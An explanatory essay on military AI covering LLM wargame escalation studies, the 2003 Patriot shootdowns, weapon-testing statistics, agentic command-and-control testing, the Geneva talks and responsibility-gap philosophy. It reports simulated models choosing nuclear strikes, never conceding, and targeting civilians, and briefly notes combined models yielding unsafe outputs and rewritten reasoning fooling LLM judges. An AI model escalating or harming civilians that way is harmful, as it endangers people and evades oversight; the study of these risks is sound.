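Concern about escalation goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some escalation. It was often sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases it ended in nuclear use. Those models have long been superseded, but Xu and colleagues obtained similar results with 12 later models in 2025, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

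Newer models still escalate, but how far depends heavily on the set-up. In the scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of any model's answers.

Payne's simulation produced far more nuclear use. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played 21 games over more than 300 turns. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose one.

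GPT-5.2's behaviour also depended on whether the scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Someone who had watched only the open-ended games would have judged it the most cautious of the three models. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. There were also few games.

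*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined whom GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, also superseded, were willing to harm in 90 simulated crises. All three models chose some civilian targets. Llama did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90 times. A score for the civilian casualties the models would accept rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped early would have understated their willingness to harm civilians.

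Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the alarm about escalation is exaggerated. They repeated a simplified version of the simulation by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tested two simple ways to reduce escalation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before each move cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

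The experiment shows that a model's tendency to escalate is not fixed. But it covered one model, with ten runs for each setting, and did not measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their aims. The additions made up fewer than 50 words of a prompt of about 1,800. If so few words can halve the escalation score, other, untested words might raise it. Jensen and colleagues found some evidence of this. Adding two sentences, one describing a threat to the state's survival and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, increased DeepSeek's nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points but had no significant effect on five of the other models.

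### Several systems at once

Systems that work well separately can fail when people connect them. One system's output becomes another's input, and the makers of the second may never have tested it on such inputs.

Suppose one contact in ten on a radar screen is a missile. A classifier recognises 90 per cent of missiles and wrongly labels 10 per cent of other contacts as missiles. If it reports a missile, there is a 50 per cent chance that it is right. If a second classifier with the same error rates independently reports a missile too, the chance rises to 90 per cent. But if both classifiers use the same radar data and make the same mistakes, the second report adds no information and the chance stays at 50 per cent. A command system that treats the two reports as independent will be far too confident, even though each classifier has the error rates its makers promised.

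Systems can also escalate in response to each other. In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, nations tended to enter arms races as each responded to the others' preparations. Payne's game made misunderstandings more likely through a rule that occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one. The opponent could not tell that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in an all-out nuclear war because of this rule. It had chosen less aggressive but still extreme moves, a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded but limited nuclear campaign in the other.

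### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Most of these mechanisms are older than machine learning. Patriot, an American air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, follows rules that people wrote by hand. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

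The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to a British military summary quoted in The Register (2004), the Patriot unit had mistaken it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had checked again.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution contributed to the second shootdown. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the officer had either forgotten or never known that the units below were in automatic mode, so the first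 launcher to become ready fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18.

The system pursued its goal literally, because it followed its software's definition of "ready" instead of the officer's meaning. The incident was also an interaction effect, in which the false track, the standby rule, the automatic mode and the order combined to destroy an aircraft, although the standby rule existed to prevent such mistakes.

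Patriot had also faced a kind of distribution shift. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, in crowded skies where it was much easier to confuse objects. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors during development.

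In Iraq, friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot mistakenly shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but those two aircraft made up nearly one in five of the 11 targets it engaged. The board also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had "performed very poorly", that air-defence systems shared too little information, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

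The board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of each shootdown. But Hawley had foreseen this kind of accident. In 1992 he urged the Army, without success, to be cautious about using Patriot in automatic mode, and he was not surprised by the shootdowns when the Army asked him about them in 2004.

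## How predictable is predictable enough

Nobody can test a weapon in every situation where it will be used, so the people who approve it must judge it from a sample of trials, and even a perfect record in those trials is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers put a weapon through *n* trials and it never attacks the wrong thing. Its true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because a weapon that rarely fails will often get through a short test. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any *p* that would have made the clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they cannot rule out is the one for which

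(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a weapon has no failures in a set of trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials. After 100 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a weapon attacks wrongly in fewer than 1 trial in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a wrongful engagement. If one occurs, they need about 47,000 trials in all.

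In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. To show beforehand that its rate was lower than that, the US Army would have had to fly about 60,000 sorties past Patriot units without a mistake. That is nearly 50% more than the coalition flew in the war.

Whether an error rate is low enough depends on how many times the weapon could make the error. If 1,000 drones each pass 100 civilian vehicles, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per vehicle means about ten wrongful attacks.

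The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If testers film 300 scenes and run each one 100 times, the 30,000 trials are not independent. A weapon that responds to a scene the same way each time has in effect passed only 300 trials, and the bound is 1 per cent. Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but the bound then applies to the simulated world.

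An adapting enemy breaks the assumption that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a recogniser always mistakes a bus for a troop carrier if a certain kind of netting covers it, and only 1 test case in 100,000 shows such a bus. A run of 30,000 trials has a 74 per cent chance of missing the fault. An enemy who discovers it can put netting on every bus in a town, to waste the attacker's munitions or to provoke an atrocity, and the failure rate is then largely up to the enemy. (Ordinary distribution shift can have the same effect without anyone intending it.)

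After a software update, the weapon in use is no longer the one that passed the trials. Strictly, testers should start counting trials from zero again, because a change that fixes one error can introduce another. A maker that updates its software every month would have to complete 30,000 new trials every month. In practice, testers rerun old cases on the new version, which catches errors that have come back. But if the engineers used those cases to correct the software, a clean result is only weak evidence of how it will behave in other cases.

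The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets no maximum failure rate. Its January 2023 version requires realistic testing, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and more testing after changes to the system. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or request the operator's input. It must also allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and they largely decide how much testing is enough.

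In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of them from the Pentagon's AI office, accept that testers often cannot collect enough data to cover every foreseeable use. They propose basing approval on a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable within a defined scope. The approval would lapse unless someone kept checking the system in service.

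### Testing agents in command and control

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing methods can support such promises. They drew 240 testing practices from public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them.

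| What testers assume | Why it may fail for an agent | What Richard and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one test can stand for many cases | The agent combines its tools into actions that nobody listed | Approve it only for a stated role and setting, and judge each step as well as the final answer |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult | Record where and when it obtained each input |
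| The set of connected systems is fixed | New tools and subagents join after approval | Check high-consequence actions against formal rules before they take effect |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step depends on the one before, so small differences grow | Run the same task many times to measure normal variation, then watch for anything larger |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | The agent's memory changes its behaviour without any update | Compare it with a frozen copy and reopen approval if the two diverge |
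| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its own priorities | Trace and replay runs to find what caused a change, then judge whether it was justified |
| Well-tested parts make a predictable whole | Agents pass each other free-form messages | Test the assembled system, and plant known faults to see how they spread |
| An operator can step in | The system is opaque, fast and changeable | Left to future research on human operators |

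One of their invented scenarios shows why the first assumption matters. An agent that allocates forces proposes two transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other moves the unit that screens the main attacking force, leaving that force exposed an hour before the attack. A conventional test plan would class both as "unit reassignment" and include only one.

The best evidence on combined systems comes from outside the military. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt that the study cites, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two language models, but less than 3 per cent of the time with either model alone. Testing each model alone would have missed most of the danger.

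Some of the proposed remedies also need testing. People would take too long to read every step of thousands of runs, so developers use language models as judges. But other researchers found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, could raise a judge's false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to sort cases for human attention, but not to certify a system.

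They conclude that testers can still support narrow claims, such as that an agent's plans vary within a measured range in one staff role, but not a broad claim that the agent is safe. Some evidence can come only from use, so the decision to field an agent has to remain open to revision, the test results need an expiry date, and the remaining uncertainty needs a named owner.

The study does not measure how badly existing tests fail. It infers their weaknesses from the design of agents and the descriptions of test methods. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has tried them in a headquarters. Secret programmes may be ahead of the public documents. Still, some of the problems follow directly from the design of agents. If an agent remembers its last mission, the thousandth trial tests a slightly different system from the first, so the rule of three no longer strictly applies.

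### Limiting the effects

If an army cannot predict what a weapon will do, it can still limit how much harm the weapon is able to cause.

A hypothetical drone carries ten small missiles and hunts military vehicles without a data link. It searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours. Two civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre every hour, so it sees 2,000 of them. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it wrongly identifies 20 as military, enough to use up all its missiles on civilian vehicles.

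Restricting the search to the 10 square kilometres around a road junction cuts the wrong marks from 20 to 2. It also lets the commander check the whole area before launch. But enemy vehicles can escape by taking another road.

If the drone also searches for one hour instead of ten, the expected number of wrong marks falls to 0.2. Refugees have less time to arrive after the commander last looked at the area. But the army now has to know to within an hour when the enemy will come, and send another drone if the enemy is late.

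A limit on target type might restrict the drone to tanks, which look less like civilian vehicles. If that lowered its false positive rate to 0.1 per cent, it would make one wrong mark in about 50 missions. The enemy's fuel lorries would then get through, although destroying them might have stopped the tanks. There is a legal reason for this limit as well. In the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank's status is much less likely to change in this way. (The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place.)

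A limit on the number of engagements also limits the number of wrongful attacks, so a drone with one missile can make at most one, even if the estimates of traffic and error rates are far too low or the enemy has fooled the recogniser. To destroy ten tanks, the army needs at least ten of these drones, which could make ten wrongful attacks, but it can hold back the rest if it learns that the first hit the wrong target.

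Some of these limits are more dependable than others. A drone cannot fire more missiles than it carries or keep flying once its battery is empty. The area limit is less dependable because it relies on navigation, which jamming can disrupt. The limit on target type is also less dependable because it relies on the same recogniser whose errors were the original problem.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* traces most of these ideas back to a 1907 convention on sea mines, which required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition is designed to engage a single target object and has electronic features both to destroy and to deactivate itself.

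The limits on area, duration, target type and number might not have saved the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia. If the investigators are right, the drone was looking for one type of object on a single forecourt, at the end of one flight, and it could explode only once. The danger came from sending it to a petrol station in a city. The ICRC also proposes to allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. This limit would probably restrict an army most, because it would keep such weapons out of inhabited towns even when enemy tanks were parked in the streets. The ICRC also asks for human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off, as far as feasible. That usually requires a data link, which an enemy can jam or use to locate the operator.

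### The word "sufficiently"

The ICRC proposes these limits for weapons whose behaviour is predictable enough. It would prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, whether because of their design or how they are used. Users would have to be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", which includes knowing its target profile and its risk of error. The ICRC thinks weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, are likely to fail this test.

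The paper's summary and its detailed proposal set different tests. The summary refers to weapons that cannot be understood, predicted "or" explained, which in ordinary English prohibits only weapons that fail on all three counts. The proposal requires that a user can understand, predict "and" explain a weapon, so it prohibits weapons that fail on any one. If people can predict but not explain a neural network with a long record of good behaviour in stable conditions, it might be lawful under the summary's wording and unlawful under the proposal's. The ICRC's discussion of legal reviews supports the stricter version, since it requires all three.

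"Sufficiently" makes either version less strict, but the ICRC gives no figure for it. In its view, the prediction must be good enough for the user to tell whether the weapon can be directed at a specific military objective, and to limit its effects as the law requires. The threshold therefore depends on where the weapon is used. A false positive rate of 1 per cent might be harmless on an empty stretch of sea but intolerable in a city.

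"Sufficiently predictable" sets no numerical threshold, but neither do existing rules on attacks. The rule on proportionality forbids "excessive" harm, and the rule on precautions requires what is "feasible". People can judge an attack under those rules partly by what the commander knew about it. Judging whether a weapon was sufficiently predictable, however, requires its test results, which states usually keep secret, and the state that wants the weapon also reviews it. One government could accept 100 clean trials while another required 30,000, and both could claim to have complied.

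The ICRC argues that a commander could hardly anticipate the effects of a complex swarm, because people can know its behaviour only as probabilities. But gunners also know only the probability that a shell will land in a particular spot, and the law does not ban artillery on that ground. The objection is much stronger when nobody knows the probabilities, or when they depend on conditions that nobody can list. A ban on weapons with unknown or unstable error rates would cover these cases without ruling out every weapon that involves chance.

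The expert group in Geneva has avoided the word "predictable" in its main prohibition. The December draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), prohibits using lethal autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". This test applies to a weapon's effects and not its inner workings, so an opaque weapon could pass if its users confined it tightly enough. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft kept this prohibition and separately required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. Like "sufficiently", "adequately" leaves open how predictable a weapon must be.

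### The case for existing law

Some states think that existing law is enough. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists this view among the options that delegations put to the group in earlier years. Türkiye argued a version of it on the last day of the group's 2026 session, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. It accepted the draft as a technical reference but opposed using it as a step towards a binding treaty. It said that the draft's references to control and human judgment create no standards beyond existing IHL and do not require constant human control. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks and requires legal reviews of new weapons. It did not want the draft to impose that treaty's duties indirectly.

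This was more a statement of position than an argument, but there is an argument for it. Existing law already prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a military objective, and the ICRC concludes that an unpredictable weapon is likely to break that rule. A new prohibition is redundant if it covers only the same weapons, and if it covers more, it takes away weapons that states may lawfully use, such as a learned recogniser that protects a warship far from any civilian. A state that gives these up has no guarantee that its enemies will do the same, and the ICRC acknowledges that reluctance to give up weapons without such a guarantee has held back the elimination of landmines.

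The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a rule that repeats existing law can still be useful if states disagree about what that law requires. The ICRC reports that they do. Sari and the ICRC, for example, differ on whether operators can fulfil, before launch, their duty to verify a target. A treaty could settle such questions in advance instead of leaving each state to answer them for itself, as existing law does.

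The second half is stronger. The ICRC openly wants rules that go beyond existing law, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and militaries would lose some advantage by following them. Whether that loss is justified depends on how much harm the weapons would otherwise do and how many military powers would accept the same rules.

### The Geneva talks after November 2026

The expert group had until the end of 2026 to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument". According to a later United Nations transcript, it finished in September, when it adopted by consensus a report with a set of elements that leaves open whether the instrument should be binding. The ICRC had called the July draft a strong enough basis for negotiations, but objected that it contained no ban on targeting people and no longer restricted attacks to objects that are military by nature.

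Shortly before the report was adopted, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, clarified that the exception for a "specific group of targets" covers a particular formation that the attackers have identified, but not a category within which the weapon finds its own targets. This strengthens the case for classifying the Zaporizhzhia drone as an autonomous weapon.

The CCW's 128 member states, which work by consensus, were to decide the next step at the treaty's Review Conference in November. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

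The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, describes the result as a minimal agreement. The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. But the states agreed on 21 November to start developing rules.

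Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Before the November conference, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that in den Bosch saw a risk of such a breakaway treaty if the CCW could not agree. A treaty negotiated without the consensus rule could set stricter limits than the Geneva text, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. Members might also withdraw, as several European countries recently did from the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia.

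## The argument that no one is morally responsible

Even a weapon that an army has tested well and confined tightly will sometimes kill someone it should not. Some philosophers argue that, with certain weapons, nobody would be morally responsible for such a death, and that this alone is a reason not to use them.

### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings, which the second Patriot shootdown of 2003 can illustrate. In that incident, an officer's order to ready the launchers unintentionally caused one to fire.

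Causal responsibility means having contributed to a result. The officer and the interference that produced the false track were both causally responsible. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job, such as an officer's duty to know what mode the launchers are in. Legal responsibility is whatever the law attaches to an act, and it sometimes falls on people who did nothing wrong, such as an employer who must pay for an employee's mistake. Moral responsibility makes it right for other people to respond to someone in certain ways because of what that person did.

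One such response is to demand an explanation, and another is to blame. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) gives the example of a mountain rescue commander who orders rangers to attempt a risky rescue, in which the injured climber and one ranger die. The commander is answerable, meaning that others may ask for the reasons behind the decision and perhaps for an apology. But if the risk was reasonable, the commander is not blameworthy, because blame requires a fault.

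Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. Under the control condition, the person must have been able to affect what happened by choosing differently. Under the knowledge condition, the person must have known, or should have known, what the choice might lead to. An officer who never looked at a weapon's test results therefore cannot plead ignorance of what they showed.

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be answerable but nobody meets the conditions for being answerable. Himmelreich defines one important kind as a case where nobody is responsible for what a machine did, but a human who had done the same thing would have been. The machine must be able to decide and act without being a moral agent. This definition excludes floods and landslides because no agent causes them.

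### Matthias on learning machines

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, and so passes control from the maker to the user. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Occasionally neither is responsible. For example, a technician on Earth might be steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss.

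Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, notes how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to judge new ground. If it falls into a hole, the operator can point out that no command sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. The general argument is this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
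2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings that its makers and operators cannot foresee.
3. So neither its makers nor its operators can adequately predict or control some of its actions.
4. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias considers it unrealistic for people to give up such machines, and concludes that morality and law must find a way to deal with the gap.

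The second premise covers fewer weapons than one might expect. If engineers freeze a recogniser after training, it learns nothing on the battlefield, and they can test the same version that will be deployed. Matthias would still call it a black box, since people can infer what a neural network has learned only from its behaviour. But that is a reason to test it more, and good tests restore some of the ability to predict what it will do. An LLM agent with a memory fits the premise better, because its experience on one mission can change what it does on the next.

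The first premise is the main weakness, because it treats control over a risk as no control at all. People regularly hold each other responsible for risks. A driver who speeds past a school is responsible for the danger, even though he cannot predict which child, if any, the car will hit. Matthias considers the reply that makers can predict a learning machine statistically, but rejects it because errors remain possible even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. Yet he concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without a proper warning. If so, people can be held responsible for the decision to sell or use the machine, where control and knowledge are much easier to find.

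### Sparrow on killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws the stronger conclusion that some weapons must never be used. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It is not a mistake. The machine knows that they want to surrender and has its own reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that it wants revenge for destroyed robots. If a human had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow's argument can be set out in six steps:

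1. An army may use a weapon in a just war only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. They cannot justly blame the programmer, who neither controlled nor predicted the machine's choice.
3. They cannot justly blame the commander, who did not control it either.
4. They cannot hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate.
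6. So the army may not use the weapon.

An army could hold the commander responsible anyway. Sparrow replies that this would be unfair to the commander, so the army would wrong either its own officers or the people its weapon might kill.

### Must someone be responsible for every death?

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect and to consequences. Sparrow argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Courts also cannot punish war crimes if nobody can identify the culprits. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, so the premise rules out only weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

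Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, object that the crucial question is how much risk a weapon imposes and on whom. Suppose the careless crews of one weapon kill 100 civilians in a campaign. Another weapon would do the same job but kill ten, through faults for which nobody is responsible. Sparrow's premise rules out the second weapon but not the first, although the civilians have good reason to prefer the second.

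Sparrow could reply that respect does not depend on numbers, and that ten people suffer a separate wrong when nobody answers for their deaths. That is persuasive if the army did not care whom it killed. But an army can show respect before anyone dies, by testing its weapons and choosing the safer one. Sparrow's comparison with anti-personnel mines supports this. He says that nobody takes responsibility for who dies in a minefield, but somebody decided to lay the mines. That decision is wrong because whoever made it was indifferent to the victims, and an army can be indifferent with any weapon.

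### The programmer and the commander

Sparrow argues that programmers are not to blame if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong target, since the buyers then accept the risk. This moves responsibility to the buyers, so someone is still responsible. His more important argument is that a truly autonomous machine goes beyond its programming, so blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. But programmers control a machine more directly than parents control a child, since they choose its training data and set the threshold at which it fires. Programmers who do this carelessly are at fault, as Sparrow agrees. If they were careful, this objection does not refute his second premise.

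Sparrow's third premise is harder to defend. He accepts that if autonomy only makes a weapon less predictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the commander is responsible for the decision to fire. He thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because its orders influence its actions without determining them. But he admits that what this means "must remain somewhat mysterious".

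Sparrow defends this argument by comparing autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but don't have enough moral understanding to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller reply that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and nobody doubts that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the resulting deaths. Simpson and Müller accept that there can be a gap in responsibility when children kill, as when two ten-year-olds murdered a toddler in Britain in 1993 and, they presume, the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. That case differs from Kony's because nobody had armed the boys and sent them to fight.

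This reply works best for a weapon that is plainly unfit for its task. Deploying a well-tested weapon is more like lending a car to someone who has passed a rigorous driving test than like negligently giving a learner the keys and walking away.

Himmelreich's objection covers well-tested weapons too, because it rests on control instead of negligence. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if giving some order would produce the outcome in all relevantly similar situations and not giving it would prevent the outcome in all of them. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander does not control whether it attacks a particular truck, since in slightly different conditions the same order would have led it to another truck or to none. But the commander does control whether the people in the region face any risk from the weapon. Himmelreich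 compares this to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but is clearly responsible.

The killer, however, makes a death certain, while the commander of a reliable weapon may create only a tiny chance of a wrongful one. Himmelreich says the commander controls whether the weapon attacks some targets or none, which is little more than controlling whether to deploy it. That is enough to make the commander answerable for taking the risk, as Himmelreich claims, but not blameworthy for the death. He leaves open how improbable a result can be before it no longer counts. The knowledge condition is easier to meet, because every commander knows that weapons make mistakes, and tests give some idea of how often.

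A paper from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, HCSS (2025), also traces responsibility to the decision to deploy. It argues that if a weapon's unpredictability may lead to great loss of life, the politicians and commanders who knew or should have known this are morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows. Burri (2017), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, rejects the idea that a targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because a machine made it. Himmelreich cites her to support the view that someone may have to explain a harm, and even apologise for it, without being to blame.

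The most radical version denies that the machine decides anything in a morally important sense. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". This view fits the weapons in use today, and Sparrow himself says that existing weapons are comparable to other long-range ones. His argument is about future machines that act on their own goals. Simpson and Müller suggest drawing the line where a system can choose its own ends. An LLM agent that breaks an order into smaller goals comes closer to choosing its own ends than a recogniser looking for fuel tanks, but a commander still sets the main goal.

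### The machine and the institutions behind it

Sparrow's fourth premise rests on what punishment requires. Locking up, damaging or destroying a robot might satisfy people's need for revenge, but in his view it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. A robot that could suffer like that would also have moral claims of its own, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, discusses this as the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The debate matters little for current weapons such as the Molniya, since nobody seriously proposes to punish them.

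The fifth premise is more doubtful, since Sparrow considers only the programmer, the commander and the machine. In his chapter on move 37, Simpson argues that some person or organisation is always responsible, especially those who authorise a weapon and regulate its use. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke looks to the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among its members. *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023) reports that Patrick Taylor Smith proposes a form of collective responsibility to solve the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that no one person seems responsible for it.

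These proposals make it harder to claim that nobody is responsible, but people can share responsibility without being to blame. If 50 people each did their part with proper care, none of them is to blame for the combined result. Their institution may still be at fault, for example if it had no procedure for passing error reports back to the engineers. If its procedures were also sound, people must still answer for a resulting death, although nobody is to blame for it.

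### Responsibility without blame

Simpson and Müller accept this result. They borrow the idea of a tolerance level from engineering, which is how reliable a system has to be. This level depends on what greater reliability would cost, how much the system is worth, how much harm its failure would do, and who would suffer that harm. If a 7-tonne lorry brings down a bridge with a 5-tonne limit, the driver is responsible. If the bridge collapses because there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building it to survive such a flood would have wasted resources.

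A weapon's tolerance level might allow it to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. If everyone kept to the rules and the weapon met that standard, nobody would be blameworthy for the civilian deaths, even though each would be a tragedy. Simpson and Müller call this a blameworthiness gap. The gap need not cancel other duties. For example, they say a drug company may owe compensation to a patient who suffers a rare side effect, even if the company was right to sell the drug.

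The obvious objection is that the soldiers who stay at home get the benefit while civilians on the other side bear the risk. Simpson and Müller answer with imaginary policies, two of them from the philosopher James Lenman. Each applies to 20 million people who face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
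| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but seems wrong, because it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that others can be safer. Policy G also distributes risk unequally, but it raises nobody's risk. An autonomous weapon is like G if the enemy's civilians face less risk from an army that uses it than from an all-human one. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapon reduce the risk to those civilians and that the remaining risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

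It is difficult to show that a weapon meets the first condition. The army has to estimate both risks, but tests often cannot confirm that an error rate is very low. It also has to count attacks that it would not have made without the weapon. If a drone halves the risk in each attack but is so cheap that the army attacks four times as often, the total risk to civilians doubles. The average risk can also fall while the risk to one group rises, which would make the weapon like F instead of G.

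### Volunteering to be responsible

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's charge of unfairness, since the person has agreed to the arrangement. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty, just as a general who agreed to accept punishment for every crime in a city would not be guilty of burglaries other people committed there.

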